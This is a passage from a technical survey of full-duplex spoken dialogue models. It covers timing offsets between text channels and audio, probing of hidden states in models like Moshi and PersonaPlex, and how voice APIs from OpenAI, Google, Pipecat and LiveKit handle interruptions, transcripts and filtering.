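| fifteen | 1.65 | 1.60 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

Both models have a WER of zero, but the offsets tell them apart immediately. An evaluator can measure them with forced alignment, after dropping any words that differ between the text and the audio. If the first text token of word i appears at step s(i) and its sound starts at time a(i), the offset is

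d(i) = a(i) − 0.08 · s(i),

with the model's own step length in place of 0.08 if it differs.

An evaluator should look at the spread of the offsets and any trend over the answer as well as the average, because words 200 milliseconds early and words 200 milliseconds late average out to zero. Moshi's offsets should stay within about a frame, plus a constant 80 milliseconds for its acoustic delay if the evaluator counts from when the sound can play. Kyutai's synthesizer should have a constant offset of about two seconds. In Mini-Omni the offset should grow by about 0.2 seconds with every token, and in FLM-Audio it should grow within a sentence and drop back at the next one. The evaluator should also run the aligner on recordings with known word times, since the aligner's errors could easily exceed one frame.

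*MOSS-TTSD* (2026), which describes another dialogue synthesizer, aligns every word of a script with the generated audio to work out which speaker said it. The same kind of alignment could be compared with the text channel's steps to measure timing offsets, but Liu et al., Li et al., Gong, and Kim et al. report no such offsets for a model's own speech. The nearest published figures are for speech recognizers such as Voxtral Realtime, and they compare the text with another speaker's voice.

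Some evaluations assume that the spoken words match the written ones. Chen and colleagues graded their system on a benchmark of conversational timing from its text channel, taking the frame in which each word was written as the word's time. In live use, the voice is designed to start each word three frames (240 milliseconds) later, which is long enough to matter in a test of interruptions and pauses. Chen and colleagues did not publish a measurement of how closely the voice keeps to this delay.

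## Studies of hidden states and the sounds they belong to

Transcripts and word times describe only a model's output. Researchers with access to the network can also read its hidden states, which exist for every frame, including the roughly 65% in which Moshi's text channel contains only PAD. Each of Moshi's 32 layers produces one state per frame, a list of 4,096 numbers.

Researchers use two tools to interpret hidden states. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as a word or an emotion, from the hidden states of a frozen model. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, which shows the tokens the model would rank highest if it ended at that layer. Both tools can show that a state contains information, but not that the model uses it.

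All the layers for one frame run within the same 80 milliseconds, so a word found in an earlier layer doesn't belong to an earlier frame. If "Paris" is readable from a middle layer at frame 10 and appears in the text channel at the same frame, the hidden state has no useful lead over the text. It has a lead only if "Paris" is already readable from that layer at frame 9 or earlier.

### Which state goes with which sound

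A hidden state takes in some frames and predicts others, so a researcher has to know which are which. Kim (2026), in *DiffuPlex*, gives the exact rule for PersonaPlex and a later version of it, which follow Moshi's layout. If a stream has a delay of D frames, then at position p the large network

takes in frame p − 1 − D and predicts frame p − D.

The delay is zero for the text and for both speakers' semantic tokens, and one frame for their acoustic tokens. The table applies the rule to the earlier example "It is Paris", in which "Paris" starts in frame 10. The numbers are frames.

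| Position | Text taken in | Semantic token taken in | Acoustic tokens taken in | Text predicted | Semantic token predicted | Acoustic tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | PAD | 8 ("is") | 7 ("is") | EPAD | 9 ("is") | 8 ("is") |
| 10 | EPAD | 9 ("is") | 8 ("is") | Pa | 10 ("Paris") | 9 ("is") |
| 11 | Pa | 10 ("Paris") | 9 ("is") | ris | 11 ("Paris") | 10 ("Paris") |
| 12 | ris | 11 ("Paris") | 10 ("Paris") | PAD | 12 ("Paris") | 11 ("Paris") |

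The state at position 10 produces "Pa" before the network has received any sound of "Paris". It predicts both the first semantic token of "Paris" and the last acoustic tokens of "is", so it contributes to two words.

If a researcher saves the network's input tokens next to its states and mistakes them for the output tokens, the mislabelling alone can make a state seem to contain a word 80 milliseconds before the word appears in the text. The state that produced "Pa" is then in the same row as EPAD and the last sound of "is", so if the logit lens gives "Pa" for that state, the researcher will conclude that the state for "is" already contains the next word. The opposite mistake is to assume that the state at position 10 already includes input from frame 10. Finding "Paris" there would then look like recognition of a sound, although the model had only predicted the word.

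Published studies number the states differently, so such errors are easy to make. *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (Riera, Brusco and colleagues, 2026) describes the state at time t as generating text and speech at the next time step. In Kim's scheme, the state at position p predicts frame p. The same state could therefore be number 9 in one study and number 10 in the other. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) pairs state t with the model's own token t but with the user's token t + 1.

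*DyaPlex* (2026) describes how PersonaPlex, like Moshi, sums the vectors of all its input tokens, so researchers also can't separate the streams by looking at different parts of the state. Chang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring only semantic tokens, which have no extra delay.

DiffuPlex complicates the rule further. It speeds up a model by predicting up to 16 frames in one pass, using learned placeholders for tokens that don't exist yet. From the fourth position of such a block onwards, every input is a placeholder. A hidden state there still predicts an identifiable frame, but the model computes that state without the preceding frame as input.

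### Words in the states of interleaved models

The most detailed evidence that speech states contain written words comes from models with no parallel text channel. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models built on the text model families Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The training sequences switch between text and speech tokens within a sentence. For example, "The train leaves" might be text, "at nine" speech and "fifteen" text again. Each word appears in only one form, so the models never see a word's sound paired with its spelling, and they are not trained to transcribe.

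The researchers gave the models 282 synthesized prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and 2,100 natural recordings from seven collections. For each spoken word, they checked whether the correct word was among the ten best candidates at any of its speech tokens, in any layer. They used the logit lens, linear probes and a "latent lens", which compares a speech state with the average states the same model produces when given each word as text. The table shows results for their main Llama model, which has three billion parameters.

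| Method | Current word, synthesized | Next word, synthesized | Current word, natural | Next word, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 23.9% | 71.7% | 27.1% |
| Latent lens | 68.1% | 41.2% | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 87.7% | 30.6% | 89.4% | 57.4% |

A typical word has six speech tokens and the network has 28 layers, so the correct word has about 170 chances to appear. Sternberg and colleagues therefore checked how often other words of similar frequency appeared when given the same chances. With the latent lens and the probes, the control words for the current word appeared only 6 to 15% of the time, so the many chances don't explain the result. Even when only the top candidate counts, the logit lens finds 37% of the current words in the synthesized prompts.

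The text-like stage occupies most of the network. Under the logit lens, speech tokens in total had most of the probability up to about layer 2, text tokens from there to layer 25, and speech tokens again in the last three layers.

Within a word, the correct reading usually appears late and briefly. The logit lens recovers 9.2% of words at their first speech token, 33.9% at their last, and 61.7% at one or more positions. Some words build up gradually, with the lens showing "king" before "kingdom" and "lie" before "lime". It also shows "line" for "lime", a plausible mishearing. A researcher who compared a single mid-word reading with a text channel could easily mistake an unfinished word for a disagreement between the two.

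The states also contain words that nobody has spoken yet. At the end of a prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, the logit lens shows "London". Across the prompts, it finds the correct answer 41.6% of the time. If Moshi's states contain upcoming words in the same way, they could reveal part of a sentence before the text channel does. But a language model predicts what comes next, so a readable next word may be one of several candidates, and the model may never say it.

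These percentages can't be applied to Moshi. They were measured on speech that the researchers supplied, so they are weak evidence about the speech a model generates. They also depend heavily on training. A Llama model trained on both text and speech, but without interleaved data, reached only 3.8% for the current word, and an interleaved model without prior text training reached 2.2%. Moshi starts from a text model, but it is trained on parallel streams instead of interleaved data.

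The layers may differ as well. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a nearly reversed pattern in a synthesizer. Sparse autoencoders split a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In this model, the features were mostly audio in layers 16 to 20 and mostly text in the final state. A few features responded to the same word both as text and as audio.

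Sternberg and colleagues also compared versions of their models and found that those with more readable words tended to score higher on spoken tests of factual knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.70. They rightly call this an association, since better training could improve both. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) applies a stronger test to models that take speech as input. It removes the linearly readable information about a concept from the hidden states to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

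### Training the internal text predictions

A text channel shows the sampled tokens but not the probabilities behind them. If "nine" has a probability of 55% and "ten" has 45%, the channel may show "nine" with no sign that the choice was close. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) train these hidden probabilities directly in *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*.

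The model takes a spoken prompt without a transcript. A special token then switches it to generating text and speech one word at a time. For each word, it outputs the text, an end marker, the speech, and another end marker. These markers show which speech tokens the model assigned to each written word. Counting the speech frames before a word gives its approximate time in the audio. The markers don't guarantee that the speech contains the right word or the whole word.

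During training, a frozen copy of the original text model reads the correct text and predicts each next token. The speech model learns to match its predictions by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where p(v) is the text model's probability for token v and q(v) is the speech model's. Suppose the text model gives "fifteen" 60% and "thirty" 40%. If the speech model gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.38, but if it gives both 50%, the divergence is only 0.02. The full training loss is

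L = (1 − λ) · L(text) + λ · KL + L(speech),

where L(text) is the usual loss for predicting the correct text token and λ sets the strength of the matching.

Writing each word before speaking it lowered the perplexity of the transcribed speech from 151.7 for a speech-only model to 58.9, even without the matching. Training on interleaved text and speech brought no improvement over speech alone. Together with the results of Sternberg and colleagues, this suggests that a model gains more from writing words out than from only having them in its hidden states. The comparison is indirect, because nobody tested whether Chou and colleagues' interleaved model had readable words in its hidden states.

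Matching the text model's predictions then improved factual accuracy, both in writing and in transcribed speech. This is good evidence that knowledge in the text predictions can carry over into speech. But the main version with matching also trained on text alone in about a fifth of its batches, which helps a model retain facts, so the gain in that version can't all be credited to the matching.

### Similar states, different answers

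In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that produce similar hidden states for speech and text also treat the two the same way. They gave four models the same questions in spoken and written form. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of states are arranged relative to one another and gives identical arrangements a score of 1.

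In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the hidden states for spoken and written versions of the same input became similar in the middle layers, but the answers still differed. On a set of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 72.7% correctly from text and 59.9% from audio. Transcribing the audio first raised accuracy on the spoken problems to 67.4%, so the model had trouble using words that it could have extracted from the audio.

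Hsu and colleagues then tracked the answer margin, the probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival. In the last six of 28 layers, the written version's margin was 0.135 higher on the 233 problems the model solved only in writing, and the spoken version's was 0.230 higher on the 107 it solved only in speech. Because the researchers grouped the problems by outcome, these figures show where in the network the two versions separate but not why.

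One possible reason is attention, which a transformer uses to weigh earlier tokens. In the last layers, attention to speech was spread over nearly four times as many tokens as attention to text. Changing the attention while keeping the input fixed changed how strongly the model separated the candidate answers, but didn't specifically favour the correct one.

Low similarity is just as hard to interpret. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models that perform well on many tasks had CKA scores of only 0.36 to 0.43 where speech enters the language model. A variant of the paper's own system had a higher CKA score than the final version (0.71 against 0.64) but did worse on three benchmarks.

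Both studies concern models that answer in text, but their results should also make researchers cautious about spoken output. Even if the hidden state during the spoken word "fifteen" resembles the state for the written word, the network may use the two differently. A probe trained on written words could identify the right word in a middle layer without reliably predicting how the model will use it.

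### Probes of Moshi and its descendants

Chang and colleagues come closest to decoding words from the hidden states behind Moshi's text channel. They applied the logit lens to PersonaPlex while it listened to a request that included "their pros and cons" and its text channel contained mostly PAD. In the middle layers, the lens decoded "own" and "pro" after "their", then "con" and "cons" after the following "and". While the model spoke, the words decoded from these layers followed its own text.

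These examples show that hidden states can contain words that never appear in the text channel. But these are the user's words, and some anticipation of them is expected because PersonaPlex, unlike the original Moshi, also predicts the user's audio tokens when it runs. The word readings are also individual examples, whereas Sternberg and colleagues report recall figures.

The team also measured how strongly the states predicted the user's next sound. When a user interrupted, the strength of this prediction took 7 to 8 frames, or about 0.6 seconds, to recover, and PersonaPlex often missed the first word. Adding a vector that pushed the states towards listening for three frames raised the share of answers that named the first word from 40% to 72%. This is causal evidence that the states matter for hearing the user. The text channel would not directly show this delay in listening.

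*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) looked in Moshi's hidden states for emotion, which a transcript doesn't record. Kuli placed emotional recordings in Moshi's own speech channel, together with their transcripts, and trained probes on the resulting states. For speakers who weren't in the training data, the probe on the best layer identified the emotion correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five categories.

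Kuli then added emotion vectors to three layers during free conversation and compared the transcribed speech with the text channel. The word error rate rose from 10.7% to between 13.5% and 35.6%, depending on the emotion. In a separate test with supplied text, random vectors of the same size had little effect, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The emotion vectors can affect both the text and the voice, and the error rate doesn't distinguish between a voice that said different words and one that became harder to understand. Kuli used a compressed version of Moshi, which may help explain why the error rate without added vectors was already well above the roughly 2% measured in long conversations.

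To study the timing of turns, Riera and colleagues let two copies of Moshi talk to each other in 2,880 conversations of 100 seconds each. They then trained small recurrent networks to predict the ends of speech stretches and changes of speaker from Moshi's final-layer states. The networks did better than chance, even with states from 1.92 seconds earlier. The researchers consider the scores at long delays optimistic, because all the conversations started from the same kind of prompt and a network could learn their typical rhythm.

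In Gong's MiniMind-O, the speech module directly receives a hidden state from the text-writing module. The state comes from the third of eight layers, before the network has settled on its next text token. Taking it from too deep a layer made the speech match the text less well. Gong attributes this to the last layers specializing in choosing a text token and losing information needed for speech. In this design at least, the voice depends on content that the sampled token doesn't carry.

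### Testing the states against the text

No published study appears to test whether the hidden states of Moshi, Mini-Omni or their descendants encode words before the text channel outputs them, or conflict with that channel. A suitable experiment would have Moshi generate speech freely, save every layer's states, and use forced alignment to find when each word is spoken. Researchers would then train probes on the states to predict each word at offsets from one second before it is spoken to one second after. A second set of probes would receive only the text tokens written so far. If the first set predicted a word correctly several frames before its text appeared, and the second set could not, the states would encode that word earlier than the text.

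Nishi found that Moshi's output probabilities gave almost no warning of unprompted speech, even one frame ahead, so the final layer is a poor place to look for an early sign. Any earlier sign would have to be in the intermediate layers, or in a form that the output layer doesn't pick up.

Mismatches between the text and the spoken word are the most informative cases, because a probe could show which of the two words the hidden state contains. They are rare in Moshi, where a 2% disagreement rate gives only about 200 mismatches per 10,000 spoken words, some of them caused by the speech recognizer. PersonaPlex would supply more, because its rate exceeds 20% after eight minutes of conversation. Researchers could then erase the word from the state and check whether the speech changes, which would show whether the model uses that information or a probe can merely read it.

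Mini-Omni's text runs far ahead of its audio, so the text channel doesn't show when each word is spoken. The same probes could provide that timing if they reliably identified the word being spoken.

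## Observations of voice systems in use

Commercial voice services send text and audio over a network and usually generate both faster than the audio plays. The text can get nearly a minute ahead of the voice. When a user interrupts, the service has to work out which of the written words the user heard.

### An interruption after ten seconds

*Qwen3.8-Omni* reports response times for the model's realtime service. The Qwen Team sent it recorded requests and asked for answers of more than 200 text tokens. After a six-second request, the first text reached the user's client program in 0.59 seconds and the first audio in 0.98. Text then arrived at 85 tokens a second, and generating the audio took 0.154 times as long as playing it.

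The figures include network delays, but timing began when the client submitted a request it had already uploaded. In a live conversation, the user also waits for the service to detect that they have stopped talking.

Suppose an answer has 200 text tokens and the voice speaks 3.5 of them a second, so the speech lasts 57 seconds. At the measured speeds, the answer proceeds as follows:

| Time since the request (s) | Text written (tokens) | Speech generated (s) | Speech heard (s) | Text heard (tokens) |
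|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 34 | first audio | 0 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 200 | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 200 | 57 | 9 | 32 |
| 58 | 200 | 57 | 57 | 200 |

A user who interrupts at ten seconds has heard about a sixth of the text. The server has already generated all of the text and finished the audio at 9.8 seconds, so cancelling generation has no effect. Only the playback position shows where the user stopped listening, because the text and audio tokens on the server cover the whole response.

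### Cutting the record where playback stopped

Developers connect to OpenAI's voice models through its Realtime API. OpenAI's guide *Realtime conversations* describes two ways to find where an interruption cut off the audio. With WebRTC (a standard for live audio in browsers) or SIP (a standard for phone calls), the server buffers the outgoing audio and tracks how much has played. After an interruption, it removes the unplayed part from the conversation. With a WebSocket (a two-way data connection), the developer's program plays the audio, so it must stop playback and report how many milliseconds the user heard.

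Either way, the model's record of its own audio should end about where the user stopped listening. The transcript is harder to correct. The interface provides no shortened version because, according to OpenAI, the model doesn't have enough information to "precisely align transcript and audio". The guide describes removing the text of the unplayed portion, while OpenAI's reference documentation describes deleting the server's transcript. Developers will probably have either the full transcript or none.

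The deletion also doesn't affect copies a developer has already saved. In *OpenAI Realtime How to correctly truncate a live streaming conversation*, a developer who had connected the service to phone calls found that pieces of transcript kept arriving even when the program later cleared their audio. In *Truncating Realtime Audio Transcriptions*, another developer found that the model seemed to register roughly where the interruption came, but the saved transcript ran on past it. Loading that transcript into a new session would give the model a history that includes words the user never heard.

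One reply in that thread proposes running Whisper on the shortened audio to get a new transcript. This takes extra computing but seems worthwhile for important records. A recognizer may get a few words in a hundred wrong, whereas in the example above the listener never heard 168 of the 200 written tokens.

Reports about earlier OpenAI models suggest that words the user never heard could stay in the model's memory as well as in the log. In *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a developer reported that the transcript still contained 5 to 10 seconds of unheard speech after the program asked the server to cut it. Another developer asked the model to count to 50 and interrupted it at 5. When asked what number it had reached, the model gave a number in the twenties or thirties.

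Counting is a good test because the numbers show how far the speech has got, and anyone can repeat it in a minute. The developers in the thread disagreed about whether the extra numbers came from the transcript or from audio that the server failed to remove, and the test can't show which. The reports are undated and concern models from the GPT-4o period. The developer who started the thread wrote that the problem had shrunk within weeks, so the figures may not apply to current models.

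Google has a different rule for its Gemini voice models. After an interruption, the session history keeps only what the server had already sent to the client, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*. But the client may not have played all of it. The *Live API* technical reference explains that the server generates content as quickly as possible and that clients may buffer it for playback. If a service with this rule ran at the speed of Qwen3.8-Omni and sent audio as soon as it was ready, all 57 seconds would be in the history when the user interrupted at ten seconds.

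In *Livekit interrupt logic*, a developer found such a surplus in a real phone agent by comparing the audio that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had sent with the audio of the call. Gemini had sent the sentence well past the word where the caller interrupted, and LiveKit, the framework that connected Gemini to the phone line, had discarded the rest. Someone replied that LiveKit does this by design, so that the agent's context matches what the user heard. Under Google's rule, however, the discarded audio would still be in Gemini's own history, so LiveKit's record of the call could differ from Gemini's.

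Google also lets clients report their playback status. The reference says these reports delay the end-of-turn signal until playback is done, but it doesn't say they shorten the history.

Google tries to send each piece of Gemini's output transcript close to the matching audio but doesn't guarantee their exact order. It does guarantee that the last piece comes before the message marking the end of generation or an interruption. Google's reference lists a setting for word timestamps, but the message that delivers a transcript has fields only for the text and its language, so a program can't tell from that message when each word is spoken.

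### Word times from a synthesizer

Many voice products still chain a recognizer, a language model and a synthesizer. The Gemini phone agent does not, although Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built such a chain and compared it with the Qwen-Omni models, write that all production voice agents do. Chains make interruptions easier to handle because a synthesizer can output the timing of each word it speaks.

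Pipecat's *Text to Speech* describes how the framework uses the times that synthesizers from Cartesia, ElevenLabs and Rime return for every word. A component placed after the audio output records the conversation history by adding the words that the synthesizer reports as spoken. If the user interrupts, the history should end close to the last word they heard. Developers can also use the times to show captions in step with the voice.

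Deepgram's *Interruption Handling* describes a synthesizer that separates spoken from unspoken text when a user interrupts. The client reports the playback position, and the server returns the spoken text and the remaining text. In the published example, the user interrupts after 2.34 seconds. The server returns "Sure, I can help you cancel your subscription." as the spoken text and "Let me pull up your account." as the remaining text.

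The position is measured from the start of the session. Suppose the first interruption comes at 40 seconds, and the developer then resets the counter for the next answer. If the user interrupts that answer after 10 seconds, the client reports a position of 10 seconds. Deepgram rejects any position that isn't later than the previous one, so it ignores this interruption and the client gets no divided text.

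According to LiveKit's *Text & transcriptions*, the framework can align text word by word with the same three synthesizers that Pipecat lists, but only sentence by sentence with others. Sentence-level timing leaves an uncertainty of up to 3.4 seconds for the twelve-token sentence about the Paris train.

LiveKit also has a component that estimates how much of the text has played. According to an answer in its community forum, *Chat context contains text that wasn't spoken due to interruption*, the estimate can be off by a word or two, especially in languages other than English. This error is small compared with 168 unheard tokens, but those words could include important information, such as a departure time. The same answer includes code that removes the whole interrupted message from the history. This removes the unheard words, but also the words the user heard, so the agent may repeat them.

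Word timestamps help show where the voice is in the text, but they are weak evidence of which words it spoke, because a synthesizer may copy the words in its report from its input text. Pipecat calls its record the text that the voice "actually" spoke, but that claim is too strong unless someone also checks the audio.

### Where the transcript comes from

A transcript of a system's speech may be the text that the model generated or the output of a speech recognizer run on the audio. Only the recognizer's transcript can show that the audio contained "fifty" where the model's text had "fifteen".

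| System | Source of the text for the system's speech | Source of the text for the user's speech |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Realtime API | Probably the voice model | A separate recognizer |
| Google's Live API | Model or recognizer, unclear | Probably a separate recognizer |
| Pipecat or LiveKit with a synthesizer | The language model's text, timed by the synthesizer or by an estimate | A speech recognizer |

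The entry for OpenAI's output is an inference. OpenAI describes a finished response as one that the model has "transcribed" and sent, and says that the interaction has no intermediate speech-to-text step. The lack of precise alignment also suggests that the model writes the text itself, since recognizers such as Whisper can supply word times. This evidence doesn't show whether the model writes a word before or after generating its sound.

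The evidence is mixed on whether Google's model writes its own output transcripts. Google calls them part of the server's "Generation output", which suggests that the model writes them. But developers configure them with the same options as the transcripts of the user's speech, and one option is a vocabulary list for a "speech recognition model", which suggests that a separate model transcribes the audio.

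Response times don't reveal the design either. Across six test conditions with different lengths of audio and video, the first text from Qwen3.8-Omni came 0.36 to 0.41 seconds before the first audio. In the chain that Qiu and colleagues built, the language model produced its first token after 0.30 seconds, the first complete sentence took another 0.14 seconds, and the synthesizer needed 0.32 seconds more, so the first text came 0.46 seconds before the first audio. A closed service with a 0.4-second gap between text and audio could therefore be a chain of separate programs or a single speech model with a Thinker and a Talker.

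A longer text lead is equally ambiguous. Text that finishes many seconds before the voice could come from parallel streams like Mini-Omni's, alternating blocks like GLM-4-Voice's, or an ordinary synthesizer reading a finished answer. The server can also hold text back or send it in batches, so text and audio may not even arrive in the order the model generated them. Developers can use such tests to learn how a closed product behaves, but not whether its text channel has padding, what delay it uses or whether the text determines the speech.

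### Logs, captions and filters

Suppose the 200-token answer is about a medicine, and the last 50 tokens warn against taking it with alcohol. The warning starts 43 seconds into the speech. The user who interrupts at ten seconds never hears it, but an auditor who reads the full text would conclude that the user did. Storing the playback position with each answer would prevent this mistake, provided the system can also match that position to a word.

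Some differences between text and speech are deliberate. Pipecat lets developers add text to the history that the agent never speaks, such as a marker for whether the user seems to have finished a thought. Developers can also have the agent say something like "Processing..." and leave it out of the history. Since version 1.4.0, Pipecat records such phrases unless the developer turns recording off.

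The text of a single utterance can exist in several forms. In an example from Pipecat's *word_completion_tracker*, the synthesizer receives the digits of a card number with an instruction to spell them out, the screen shows only the digits, and the conversation history has them inside a tag from the language model. Anyone comparing a log with a recording needs to know which version the log contains.

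Transcripts can also be missing entirely. In *Live API + Ephemeral Token*, a developer using a Gemini 2.5 model received spoken replies but no transcripts of either the user's or the model's speech. A filter that treats missing text as silence would let all of that speech through. Stopping the audio when its transcript doesn't arrive would be safer.

A transcript may also leave out words by design. Google offers a "smart" mode that removes filler words and false starts and applies the speaker's corrections. If someone says "nine fifty, sorry, nine fifteen", the transcript could contain only "nine fifteen". The default mode is verbatim, and an auditor should confirm that the developer kept it.

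OpenAI warns that its transcript of the user's speech comes from a separate recognizer and may differ from the model's interpretation. In the forum post *Gemini Live API*, a developer using Google's service reports saying "My wifi doesn't work". The transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the model responded about the wifi. Someone reading the log would think the model had ignored a personal problem. A safety filter run on the transcript would likewise check a sentence that the model did not respond to.

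Without word times, an app that captions the 200-token answer as the text arrives shows the last word 55 seconds before the user hears it.

This lead is useful for a filter on the model's speech. In the Qwen3.8-Omni example, the twentieth token arrives after 0.8 seconds and its sound starts after 6.4 seconds, so a filter has 5.6 seconds to act. It has less than 0.4 seconds for the first token. With Google's interface, the filter can't rely on any lead, because a transcript may arrive after its audio. The developer would have to hold back the audio until the matching text had passed the filter, which would make the user wait longer.

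Removing a phrase from a spoken answer requires aligning the text with the audio, although stopping the whole answer does not. In *Live API get output transcription timestamp*, a developer had an earlier Gemini model answer questions and describe a scene, and wanted to cut the descriptions from the audio before the user heard them. The transcript included the words to remove but not their timestamps. The developer ran Whisper on the audio to get the timestamps, but this made the system too slow for live conversation.
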